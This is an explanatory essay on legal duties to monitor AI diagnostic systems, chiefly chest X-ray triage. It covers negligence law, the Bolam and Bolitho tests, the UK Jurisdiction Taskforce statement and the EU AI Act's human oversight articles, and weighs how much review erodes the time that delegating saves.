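# Duties to monitor AI systems, and how to keep the benefit of delegating to them

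## What a duty to monitor is and how it can cancel the gain from delegating

A duty to monitor is a legal obligation to watch an AI system's operation or output and to intervene when it is faulty. The duty falls on the operator, the person or organisation that uses the system and could intervene in it. In medicine, the standard example, the operator is a hospital or a doctor. The producer is the company that makes and sells the system. Operators usually adopt AI systems to save expert time or to get more accurate decisions. Monitoring takes expert time, so the extent of the duty affects how much of the gain is left.

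An AI system reports a patient's chest X-ray as clear, a doctor signs the report, and the patient goes home. Months later, a second X-ray shows a lung tumour that was already visible on the first. If the law obliged the doctor to read the first X-ray as closely as she would have without the AI system, the hospital saved no reading time by using it. If the law did not oblige her to look at the X-ray, no one had to check for the system's error before the patient went home.

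The case is hypothetical, but British hospitals are close to it. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) put the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. They ask whether an AI system could report normal chest X-rays without a human reading them, and note that UK radiation rules currently forbid this because a human must sign the final report. Half of England's NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals, already have AI tools for chest X-rays. In *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, the UK government announced £20 million to bring them to every trust by 2029. In *AI will never replace doctors*, Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, promised that trained clinicians "will still make every diagnostic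 decision". NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early* reports that the radiology team at Kettering General Hospital assesses each scan after the AI tool has analysed it. None of this establishes how closely a clinician must examine an X-ray before signing the report.

### Fault, strict liability and the operator's three duties

In Britain and the United States, a patient who wants compensation for a medical error normally has to prove negligence. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) explain in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* that this means proving a breach of duty and that the breach caused foreseeable damage. Courts judge the breach against the standard of care, the conduct they expect of a reasonably competent person in the defendant's position. The X-ray patient would have to show that a competent doctor would not have signed the report,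 and that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome. She would also have to work out whom to sue. According to Holm and colleagues, the candidates in England include the hospital trust, either as the doctor's employer or for failing to provide a safe system of care, and the producer.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. The Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies, which reported to the European Commission in 2019, contrasts it with negligence using the example of a retailer that keeps flying delivery drones through a foreseeable storm. One drone falls and injures a passer-by. Under a negligence rule the retailer pays because it should have grounded the drones, while under strict liability it pays because its drone caused the injury. A strictly liable hospital would pay for the missed tumour whether the doctor had studied the film for ten minutes or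 had never opened it.

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) say in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* that strict liability helps courts, which no longer have to work out how much precaution was right. The paper also says that operators may use a helpful system too little under strict liability, because the operator bears the full cost of any harm while part of the benefit goes to other people. The Expert Group observed that courts in many countries have raised the duty of care so far that fault liability is hard to tell from strict liability. A duty to catch every error an AI system makes would have the same effect.

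Both the Expert Group and Buiten and colleagues list three duties an operator must meet to avoid being at fault: to choose the system with care, to maintain it, and to supervise it. A hospital would breach the first duty if it bought a system tested only on healthy adults and used it on patients recovering from chest surgery, and the second if it ignored a safety update. Supervision concerns what happens when a suitable, well-maintained system still produces a wrong report. It is the hardest of the three duties to define, and it is the subject here.

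Buiten and colleagues tie the duty to supervise to the system's autonomy. They argue that an operator who may reasonably expect a device to work entirely on its own has no duty to monitor it, and that responsibility then shifts towards the producer. This is a position in legal scholarship, not a ruling. They also expect that, if full autonomy brought heavier liability, producers would stop marketing their products as autonomous and would fill the manuals with situations in which the user still has to watch. Radiology already has a similar practice. According to Nash and colleagues, the instructions for commercial AI devices typically make the healthcare professional responsible for every resulting decision. As a counterweight, the Expert Group wanted producers to have to design, describe and market their systems so that operators can actually carry out their duties.

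### Kinds of supervision and their cost in time

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when they see a risk. The amount of work this takes can vary widely. A hospital can have someone check every output, check only some, wait for an alarm, or follow error rates over many cases.

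Results from East Kent, in England, give a sense of the scale. They come from one of eleven studies that Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed, all of them on AI systems that sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal without a human reader. In East Kent the system sorted 993 films and classified 390 as normal. Three of those 390 were abnormal. (About half of all the films in the study showed some abnormality, far more than in a screening programme, so the numbers are only a guide.)

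Checking every output means a doctor reads all 390 films to find the three. As the system improves, the doctor has to read more films for each error. In a Moscow study of 575,549 films, which Vasilev also led, the system cleared 315,491 and was wrong about 290 of them. A doctor who reread the cleared films would come across roughly one error in every 1,090.

In selective review, people check only the outputs that a stated rule picks out, usually the riskiest or least certain. Nash and colleagues mention a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even after a normal X-ray. A hospital could send the films of all such patients to a radiologist. If the rule picked out a fifth of the 390 films, the radiologist would have to read 78. The benefit would depend entirely on whether the rule picked out the films with the three errors, not on the radiologist's diligence.

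Standing ready for an alarm takes the least time per case. The overseer, the person expected to check the system's output, takes over only when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, which Gaube and colleagues call handover. This arrangement has hidden burdens, because someone has to stay available and keep the necessary skill. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal films would gradually lose their sense of what a normal one looks like. In the X-ray case, the system classified the film as normal and raised no alarm, so an overseer waiting for one would never have opened the film.

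Aggregate monitoring means checking error rates over many cases to find out whether a system has become less accurate, for instance because the hospital has bought new X-ray machines or serves a different mix of patients. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the films that the AI system has called normal. In East Kent, sampling one film in ten would have meant reading 39 films, with a nearly three in four chance of including none of the three errors. Such sampling gives the individual patient almost no protection, but it is more useful over a year. A hospital whose system cleared 20,000 films in that time at the same error rate would find about 15 errors in a sample of 2,000, enough to notice if the rate doubled. Nash and colleagues doubt that waiting for reports of harm could replace sampling, because hospitals report few incidents with medical devices.

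The time that delegating could save also varies. Vasilev and colleagues report that the AI systems took an average of 42.3% of films off doctors' lists. They call this a weighted average, but it equals the plain mean of the twelve datasets in their table. Those datasets range from 15.0% to 99.8%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital. A cautious setting lowers the share further. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which systems caught over 99% of abnormal films but recognised only 28% to 67% of the normal ones as normal, so doctors still had to read the rest.

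### The trade-off

A full check repeats the work that the hospital delegated, so the hospital saves no reading time, which is what a health service short of radiologists needs most. The AI system can still move urgent films to the front of the queue and draw attention to a shadow that a tired reader would have missed. British ministers promote the tools on these grounds, as a "second pair of eyes".

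A nominal check, in which the doctor glances at the film or only at the AI report and then signs, saves time but leaves her exposed to a negligence claim. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people the responsibility to prevent harm "but not the agency". Holm and colleagues describe how this could happen to a junior doctor in a busy emergency department. Her department's guideline directs her to use an AI system that she believes, with good reason, is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% likelihood of one condition, which fits the symptoms, and she starts treatment for it. The patient actually has a different, much less likely condition, for which that treatment is dangerous. On ordinary principles she is negligent if a specialist in emergency medicine would have decided correctly. Holm and colleagues think a finding of negligence would be wrong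 in most such cases, because the working conditions and the instruction to trust the system led her into the error. They make an exception for a clinician who accepts obviously flawed advice.

Patients can also be harmed if hospitals avoid such systems until the law is clearer. Buiten and colleagues argue that when an operator forgoes an AI system, a less safe human alternative takes its place, and the comparison should include the harm from that alternative. A tumour also goes untreated while the film showing it waits a month for a reader, even though no faulty AI output is involved. The argument depends on the AI system being more accurate, which Buiten and colleagues expect to be generally true but do not demonstrate. This assumption can fail for particular groups of patients. Nash and colleagues note that some studies found AI systems catching a smaller share of abnormal films in patients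 from ethnic minorities. Buiten and colleagues add that where a system only assists a human, the combination is safer than the human alone only if the human supervises the system properly.

### Automation bias and wrongful overrides

Proper supervision is difficult even for someone who tries. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Holm and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which she fails to act because nothing prompted her to. The junior doctor's mistake was one of commission. The missed tumour is mainly an error of omission, because no mark on the film drew the doctor's attention to it, though a doctor who signs an explicit report of "no abnormality" is also following wrong advice. Heavy workload, complex tasks, time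 pressure and confidence in the system all make the bias more likely. Hospitals buy AI systems because they have too many films and too few readers, and these conditions also increase the bias. Clinical experiments have measured how often it occurs. Holm and colleagues conclude that hospitals can reduce the bias but cannot reliably remove it. If they are right, a legal duty to check will not by itself produce effective checking.

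Overseers can also make the opposite mistake of wrongly overriding the AI system. To override is to reject or replace an output of the system, and a wrongful override replaces a correct output with a wrong human decision. For example, the system correctly reports a film as clear, but the doctor thinks she sees a nodule, and the patient has an unnecessary CT scan and perhaps a biopsy. Such mistakes add up quickly when the system is accurate. Suppose it is right about 990 films in 1,000. An overseer who corrects all ten errors but wrongly overrides one in fifty of the correct outputs leaves about twenty errors instead of ten. A missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary scan, so the count alone does not settle whether the oversight helped. Still, a legal rule that punishes doctors only for the errors they let through gives them a reason to override too often. The most demanding aim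 that Gaube and colleagues set for oversight is therefore that the overseer intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves correct ones alone.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a duty to monitor can achieve this without taking too much time and effort. Court decisions and statutes such as the EU AI Act establish what operators must do, but not whether people are able to do it. Researchers use economic models to calculate when a check is worth the effort, but the error rates and effort assumed in the models have to be measured. Experiments in which researchers deliberately show clinicians faulty AI output provide some of these measurements, usually under calmer conditions than those on a hospital ward. Mock-jury experiments test whether ordinary people would blame a doctor for following an AI system or for overriding it. Trials and records of systems in use come closest to measuring what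 matters, which is harm to patients and hours of work, but it is often hard to tell how much of a result came from the human check.

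## Court decisions and legal analysis: when a doctor must override an AI diagnosis

Mandagere (2026) observes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that very few cases about harm from AI have reached the courts. Lawyers therefore reason from the general rules of medical negligence to work out when a doctor must override an AI diagnosis. The AI system can be right or wrong, and the doctor can follow or override it, which gives four possible combinations.

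| | The doctor follows the system | The doctor overrides the system |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right | The patient gets the right diagnosis. Without an injury there is no claim. | The patient may suffer harm. The doctor is safe if her own decision met the standard of care, and exposed if a competent doctor would have accepted the output. |
| The system is wrong | The patient may suffer harm. The doctor is exposed if a competent doctor would have noticed the error, and safe if relying on the system was competent practice. | If the doctor's own decision is right, there is no injury and no claim. |

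Courts see only the combinations of AI diagnosis and doctor's decision that end in harm. If a doctor catches a hundred faulty diagnoses and wrongly overrides a correct one, only the wrongful override might lead to a lawsuit and appear in the law reports.

### The doctor's position in US law

American courts have traditionally measured a doctor against what competent doctors in her specialty customarily do, so an AI system's recommendation hardly counts. Suppose doctors usually treat an infection with one antibiotic, and an AI system recommends another that they rarely use. A doctor who prescribes the usual drug will normally escape liability even if the system was right and the patient gets worse. If she prescribes the unusual drug and the system was wrong, she risks liability. She therefore has a legal reason to follow the system only when it confirms what she would have done anyway, and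 patients lose the benefit of any unusual recommendation that is better.

Diagnosis fits this pattern less neatly, because the custom there is a way of working, such as having a doctor read each chest X-ray. A radiologist who reads the film competently but wrongly dismisses an AI alert can cite that custom in her defence, while one who signs an AI report without looking at the film cannot, at least until enough of her colleagues do the same. On this view of US law, the safest course is to read the film in full, which uses up the time the hospital hoped to save.

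Custom can change, though. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) quotes the law professor David Simon, who expects AI to reshape the standard of care gradually, "in certain subspecialties, in fits and starts". Even then, US courts commonly protect a doctor who follows the methods of a respectable minority of the profession, so a radiologist who kept reading films without AI would not immediately become negligent. That protection may weaken. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law US courts often follow, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. It relies less strictly on custom and would let courts weigh evidence-based guidelines even where customary practice falls short of them. A patient could then argue that a radiologist acted unreasonably by ignoring a well-tested system, even if most radiologists were ignoring it.

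As the standard of care changes, doctors risk liability whether they follow an AI or override it. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) discusses a paper on this problem by Medical Protection, a British non-profit that defends doctors against claims. According to that paper, a doctor who rejects a correct output may be accused of negligence, while one who follows a faulty output may become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim, even though she has little control over the system. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) adds that doctors may defer to a system against their own judgment because they expect courts to judge them in hindsight by what the AI could do. Researchers have used mock juries to study how jurors would weigh the two errors.

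A doctor who notices an abnormality but drops her finding because the AI reported none probably has the hardest case to defend. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* (Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues, 2026) analyses this situation under Japanese law. A 2018 notification from Japan's health ministry treats AI as a tool and leaves final responsibility for the diagnosis with the doctor. Ueda and colleagues conclude that when she and the AI disagree, she must make her own judgment, and that her duty of care may come to include maintaining her ability to diagnose without AI. They also expect that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors in some field, a doctor who overrides it and harms a patient could face significant liability.

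### Bolam, Bolitho and the missed tumour

To decide whether a doctor was negligent, English courts start from the test in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A doctor is not negligent under this test if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In that case, as Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a hospital gave a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraints, and he was severely injured. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether such precautions were necessary, and the defendants were not negligent because they had followed one of the accepted practices.

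*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) qualified the test. A child died after not being intubated, and the court again found no negligence, but it held that the supporting medical opinion must have a logical basis, and in particular that the experts must have weighed the relevant risks and benefits. A judge can therefore reject a practice that many doctors follow. Berz gives the example of *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), in which even a small likelihood of serious harm made failing to refer the patient indefensible.

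If a doctor missed a tumour because she only glanced at a chest X-ray before signing the AI report that it was clear, her lawyers would look for radiologists willing to testify that a brief look is proper practice for films the system has cleared. If they found a responsible group, the patient's lawyers would use Bolitho to ask whether that group had weighed the risk. The answer would depend on local error rates and on the patient. The system wrongly cleared about one film in 1,090 in the Moscow study and about one in 130 in East Kent. A brief look is easier to justify at the Moscow rate, especially if radiologists spend the time they save on films more likely to show disease. It is hard to justify at either rate for a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss. Bolam and Bolitho together could therefore permit selective review, provided that the profession has adopted it and can explain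 how it chooses which films get a brief look.

A hospital could escape liability even when a doctor clearly breached the duty to check. If the doctor never opened the film, but most careful radiologists would have missed the same faint shadow, the patient will struggle to show that a proper reading would have helped her.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

On 7 July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on how these rules apply to AI. The taskforce is a government-backed group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which covers unintended harm. The statement does not bind the courts, but Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI*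 (2026) reports that judges have directly adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce found no need for a special liability regime for AI harms. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's reasoning to clinical negligence and concludes that the Bolam test will remain central. Courts will hear expert evidence on what a reasonable professional should have done, and reasonable care will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". A doctor who does not understand the tool well enough, or does not oversee its outputs appropriately, may be found negligent. Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms* lists other ways a professional can be negligent, including choosing an unsuitable model and failing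 to validate its outputs effectively.

None of these phrases specifies how closely a doctor must check each output. "Validating" could mean that she reads every film, or that the hospital tests the system on a sample of its own films before using it and at intervals afterwards. Sample testing would preserve most of the time saved by using the system, which would be lost if she had to read every film. Expert witnesses and professional guidance will have to settle which is required, which gives bodies such as the Royal College of Radiologists considerable influence over the duty.

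The taskforce also accepts that a professional can be negligent for not using AI. Its test is whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism" would have used it, and one of its examples is a radiologist who does not use an accurate, cost-effective tool for finding tumours. Clyde & Co concede that this may seem to conflict with human oversight where the system is more accurate than the clinician. In principle, a radiologist can meet both duties by running the system and still reading the scan, but in a department with too few radiologists, doing both may take more hours than the department has.

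If the AI system was wrong but the doctor relied on it reasonably, Clyde & Co expect the defendant to argue that there was no breach of duty, so the claim fails. The patient would then have to claim against the producer. In English law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but pure software does not fit easily within its definition of a product. Radiology equipment with built-in AI might qualify, while a chatbot that a doctor consults probably would not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the definition.

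Who was careless and who pays compensation are separate questions. In *Accidental injustice*, Fotheringham and Smith argue that English law would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm from software defects, even though the algorithm contributed to the decision. The taskforce's analysis puts more weight on the hospital. An NHS trust is vicariously liable for employees who use AI carelessly, and it owes patients a non-delegable duty of care, which it cannot discharge by handing the task to someone else. Clyde & Co infer that a trust is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. It is less clear how this fits with their view that a claim fails if reliance on the tool was reasonable. Presumably the patient must still show carelessness somewhere, for example in how the trust chose the system or trained its staff.

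A trust that pays compensation may try to recover money from the producer, either under its contract or under a 1978 statute on sharing liability. How much it can recover depends partly on its bargaining position. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that powerful technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. However, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. This supports the argument of Buiten and colleagues that responsibility moves towards the producer as the operator's duty to supervise shrinks.

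### Berz's conditions for a duty to use or follow AI

Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that a doctor need not defer to a machine-learning system that supports diagnosis merely because the system is more accurate on average. Her analysis does not cover generative AI.

She first argues that a doctor cannot have a duty to use a system if using it would itself be a breach, so the system needs regulatory approval and the patient must have given informed consent. If the system is known to do worse for a group the patient belongs to, the doctor may have to tell the patient.

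Berz then gives two reasons why superior statistics are not enough. First, a doctor can rarely tell how likely the system is to be wrong about the patient in front of her. Published accuracy figures come from data that may not resemble her patients, and Berz cites research in which widely used hospital models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Second, a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform this particular doctor. Berz argues that to show negligence, a claimant would have to establish that the system's superiority was decisive for this patient and this doctor, which is seldom possible.

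A duty to use the system can arise when two more conditions hold. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, must have endorsed it, and clinicians must have enough information about its intended scope, the origin of its data and its limitations before adopting it. Using the system then becomes the default, and a doctor who does not use it has to explain why. Berz would accept as a reason that the system was unavailable, that it was not designed for such a case or that the patient refused, but she would not accept mere unease.

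Berz adds that a doctor has a duty to follow a particular output only if she can understand in clinical terms why the system produced it. A heat map over the scan, for example, can show which regions most influenced the result. Even when all the conditions are met, she need only take the recommendation seriously, and she may depart from it if she can give a clinical reason.

Relying on an endorsed system is also reasonable at first sight. Berz imagines a tool that fails to flag a brain tumour, so the doctor investigates no further and the patient suffers irreversible harm. The doctor has a good defence if she used the tool within its intended scope and heeded its stated limitations. The defence is weaker if the patient's history or laboratory tests conflicted with the tool's result, or if nobody had validated the tool for patients like this one. Berz thinks the doctor may have to investigate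 further by conventional means if the possible harm is grave and the output comes without an intelligible reason.

This gives the X-ray doctor some protection, but much less on Berz's view that relying on a system is riskier when it mainly speeds up the work than when it improves diagnosis. Tools that sort films in advance may shorten the queue, she writes, but they "cannot absolve the clinician of responsibility for false positives or missed subtleties". On that view, the doctor must check most carefully when a hospital uses AI to save her time.

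Parts of Berz's argument are open to challenge. She explains that English law holds every doctor to the standard of an ordinary skilled colleague, so courts need not examine each defendant's individual ability. If so, a system that reliably outperforms the ordinary skilled doctor is relevant even when the defendant believes she is better than average. Berz's demand for an explanation of each output is also stricter than the rule for medicines. She accepts that doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the fine details of the trials, because regulators apply clear standards of safety and efficacy. Sufficiently rigorous testing of an AI system could in principle give the same assurance. A heat map also helps least in the X-ray case, because when the system reports "no abnormality" there is no suspicious region to highlight. These objections weaken her case for explanations more than her case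 for institutional endorsement.

### Records and missing evidence

Whichever standard a court applies, it needs to know what the system reported and what the doctor did with the report, but patients often cannot find this out. In English law, a court may infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily does not happen without carelessness, unless the defendant explains it. Berz doubts that this rule will often help patients, because even a well-validated system produces some false results, so an error alone does not suggest that anyone was careless.

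Berz sees more promise in the rules on missing evidence. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to make the noise measurements that the law required. The court therefore assessed the worker's evidence more favourably and treated the employer's submissions with scepticism. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), by contrast, a missing call log did not count against the defendant, because there was no duty to keep it. She concludes that a court may draw an adverse inference about AI-assisted care if a record is missing because of a breach of duty and is of the kind that the duty was meant to preserve. The burden of proof stays with the patient, but a judge could be more willing to believe the patient if the hospital had deleted the system's outputs.

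Doctors therefore have to write more down. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who consult a chatbot to record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Such notes protect a doctor who thought carefully, but they take time with every patient. For the 390 films that the East Kent system cleared, one minute of notes per film would come to six and a half hours. A hospital could reduce this by storing outputs automatically and asking for written reasons only when the doctor disagrees. But overriding the AI would then take more work than accepting its answer, and a tired doctor may accept it to avoid the extra work.

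### Will malpractice law come to require the machine?

Berz quotes the opposite prediction from *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau. They expect that once a machine has proved better at diagnosis than doctors, the law "will require the use of the superior technology" for some kinds of diagnosis. They fear that hospitals will eventually come under legal pressure to leave the diagnosis to the machine. A doctor and a machine together may at first do better than either alone, because they make different mistakes, but the doctor's contribution becomes harder to justify as the machine improves. Doctors would then lose their skills, and if the machine's accuracy later declined, perhaps because the patient population had changed, there might be nobody left who could correct it.

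The first step of this prediction has gained support since 2019. The taskforce's radiologist example describes a duty to use superior technology, and Ueda and colleagues expect that diagnosing with AI may become the standard of care in Japan. AI is not yet the standard of care in most of medicine. The economist Anton Korinek told Bloomberg Tax, for *Medical Pros Risk Malpractice Suits by Avoiding AI Innovation*, that a duty to use AI would first require an established consensus that using it is best practice. Medical Economics reports that a team led by the law professor Sara Gerke held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons. The surgeons did not regard AI as part of the current standard of care, though many expected it to become so. The sample is small, but courts consult this kind of professional opinion under both Bolam and American custom.

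A duty to use an AI system may not remove the doctor from diagnosis, because a doctor could be required to use the system without being required to obey it. Berz cites a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases, in which groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of the doctors. Groups that combined humans and AI were more accurate still, because humans and AI made different errors. As long as that holds, a court has a reason to expect a doctor to take part. However, the study does not show that a doctor adds accuracy by reviewing an AI's output, because it pooled separate answers, whereas a reviewing doctor has already seen the AI's answer.

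It is also unclear what obeying a superior system would mean. Berz gives the figures for a breast-screening test that finds 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have the disease. Among 1,000 women, the test flags nine of the ten with cancer and about 89 of the 990 without it, so roughly ten out of eleven alarms are false. A doctor who investigates an alarm further and then dismisses it will usually be right, even with a test this good. But if the doctor dismisses the alarm for a woman who does have cancer, her record will show that the test flagged it and the doctor overrode the result.

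Such records could push the law in the direction that Froomkin and colleagues fear, even without a formal duty to defer to the AI. A stored alert makes a wrongful override easy to prove, and a doctor who followed a stored all-clear can cite it in their defense. Simon doubts that US courts will soon accept an AI output as evidence of what the standard of care required, because he thinks the AI would first have to be the standard of care. If he is right, the pressure on doctors to defer will build slowly.

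Berz's account fits present English law better, because the Bolam test protects responsible doctors who still work without AI. Over a longer period the two positions are closer, because NICE would endorse a system largely for its measured performance, and Berz says this endorsement helps to create the duty. Berz agrees with Froomkin and colleagues that better machines can change what doctors must do. They disagree about whether accuracy alone is enough, or whether a professional body must first confirm that the accuracy holds for the patients concerned.

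### Errors that the doctor could not foresee

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), which Berz cites, Andrew Selbst builds on the rule that negligence covers only foreseeable harm. A user who cannot inspect how a system reaches its results cannot foresee when it will fail, so it is hard to call her careless for not preventing the failure. A radiologist knows that films of obese or poorly positioned patients are hard to read because she has struggled with them. An AI system may fail on a film that looks easy to her because of something in its training data. If nobody could have foreseen the error, nobody was negligent, and the patient bears the loss.

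English cases limit this defence. Berz points out that a defendant need not foresee exactly how the harm would happen, as long as the kind of harm was foreseeable. Every hospital that uses a diagnostic system knows the system will misclassify some patients. But *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball struck a passer-by, established that people need not give up a useful activity to remove a very small risk. Courts weigh the size of the risk against the burden of precautions.

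Together these rules suggest a division of labour between hospital and doctor, although no source discussed here puts it quite this way. The hospital can foresee that its system will wrongly clear some films and can measure how often this happens, so it is fair to expect the hospital to monitor the error rate and act when it rises. The doctor usually cannot foresee which of the cleared films is wrong. A duty to catch the error is fair to her when there was a clue, such as the patient's symptoms, a warning in the manual or a film unlike those on which the system was tested. When there was no clue, only a complete second reading would have found the tumour, and a court that demands one in effect forbids the hospital to delegate the task.

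### Cases, claims and private settlements

Courts have had little opportunity to test these questions. In October 2025 Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the American malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics that there had been no documented US malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim, and that most insurers were reporting only limited numbers of AI-specific claims. Her statement is a year old, comes from one company and does not cover cases in which AI played a minor part. Phillips wrote in June 2026 that Britain had no body of case law applying negligence to medical AI, and that doctors and NHS trusts therefore did not know what standard they must meet.

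The closest court decisions do not address when a doctor must override an AI diagnosis. In *Dickson v. Dexcom Inc.* (2024), a Louisiana court considered whether a manufacturer could use a federal authorisation of its device to block injury claims. The case did not directly involve AI, but many AI devices reach the market by the same regulatory route. A Canadian court held an airline liable for its chatbot's false statements, but did not decide how closely a professional must check an AI output. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, who reviewed the liability risk for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, looked at injury cases involving software more generally. Cases about older software are an imperfect guide to AI, because an expert witness can go through the rules of a conventional dosing program line by line, while the reasons for a neural network's output may remain unclear even to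 experts.

The small number of judgments is weak evidence that AI rarely harms patients. Most malpractice claims end without a trial, and the parties usually keep the terms of a settlement private. An insurer may record a missed tumour as a delayed diagnosis without noting that an AI system had cleared the image, and the patient may not know this either. Claims also arrive late, because a patient who received a false all-clear may discover the tumour only when it causes symptoms. The cases that reach judgment will be a skewed sample, because defendants tend to settle those they expect to lose.

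Private settlements also deprive doctors of guidance. If a hospital settles with a patient because its radiologist spent four seconds on a film, no court decides whether four seconds was too short, and other hospitals do not learn that it was. Insurers learn the most from settlements and can change their terms in response. Srivastava says that her company has no exclusion for AI, while some other carriers limit cover to uses that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. In Europe, according to Medical Economics, some underwriters set lower limits or higher deductibles for unvalidated tools. Browne Jacobson's *AI liability in healthcare* warns that many policies still do not mention AI, so a hospital may learn whether it has cover only after a patient has sued.

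## Statutes and professional rules that require human oversight

Courts have decided very few cases on AI diagnosis, but legislators and professional bodies have written rules on human oversight. Most of these rules require a person to be able to correct an AI system, or a licensed professional to be responsible for the result. Only some require anyone to check every output, and those rarely specify how closely.

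### Article 14 of the EU AI Act: what the producer must make possible

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed of these laws. It calls the producer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". Its oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system that is a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. EU device law requires this for nearly all diagnostic software, so a chest X-ray system would normally be high-risk.

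Article 14, which Langer, Lazar and Baum reprint in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), is mainly about the producer. Its first paragraph requires the producer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. A doctor who signs AI reports without opening the films is a plausible example of such misuse. The third paragraph requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The producer can build these measures into the system or specify them for the hospital to carry out.

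The fourth paragraph lists what the producer must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to notice when it malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly;
- (b) "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to accept the output automatically or to trust it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
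- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For the X-ray system, the producer might satisfy (a) with a manual that describes the films the system often gets wrong, and (d) with a button that returns a cleared film to the radiologist's reading list. The producer may still have complied if the button works but the radiologist never presses it. Each clause describes something the overseer must be able to do, but none requires her to do it when an output is wrong.

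The fifth paragraph is stricter, but it covers only systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. A deployer may not act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The legislators explicitly required a human check of every output for this one kind of system, which is a strong argument against reading the same requirement into Article 14 for medical devices.

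### Article 26: what the hospital must do

Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to use the system according to its instructions. The hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training, and authority", and give them the support they need. It may decide how to organise its own staff and resources for this purpose. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's intended use.

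The hospital must then monitor the system's operation according to the instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the producer and the authorities and suspend use. It must report serious incidents and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Most of the remaining paragraphs cover informing workers and affected people, registration by public bodies and cooperation with regulators.

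The duty to suspend use is the closest either article comes to a duty to intervene, and it concerns the system as a whole. A hospital must stop using its system if it learns that the system misses tumours on films from a new X-ray machine. But Article 26 does not expressly require a radiologist to find and correct an individual false all-clear. A hospital could therefore argue that it is enough to monitor aggregate performance and selectively review high-risk patients.

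That argument depends on what the producer's manual says. If it tells clinicians to review every output, the hospital's duty to follow the instructions makes full review a legal obligation. Buiten and colleagues expect producers to write such instructions, which shift responsibility to the hospital. The producer may therefore determine how much reading time the hospital saves.

A breach of either article can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although member states decide how far public bodies can be fined. The patient receives none of this money, and her compensation depends on national negligence law and product liability law, since the Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

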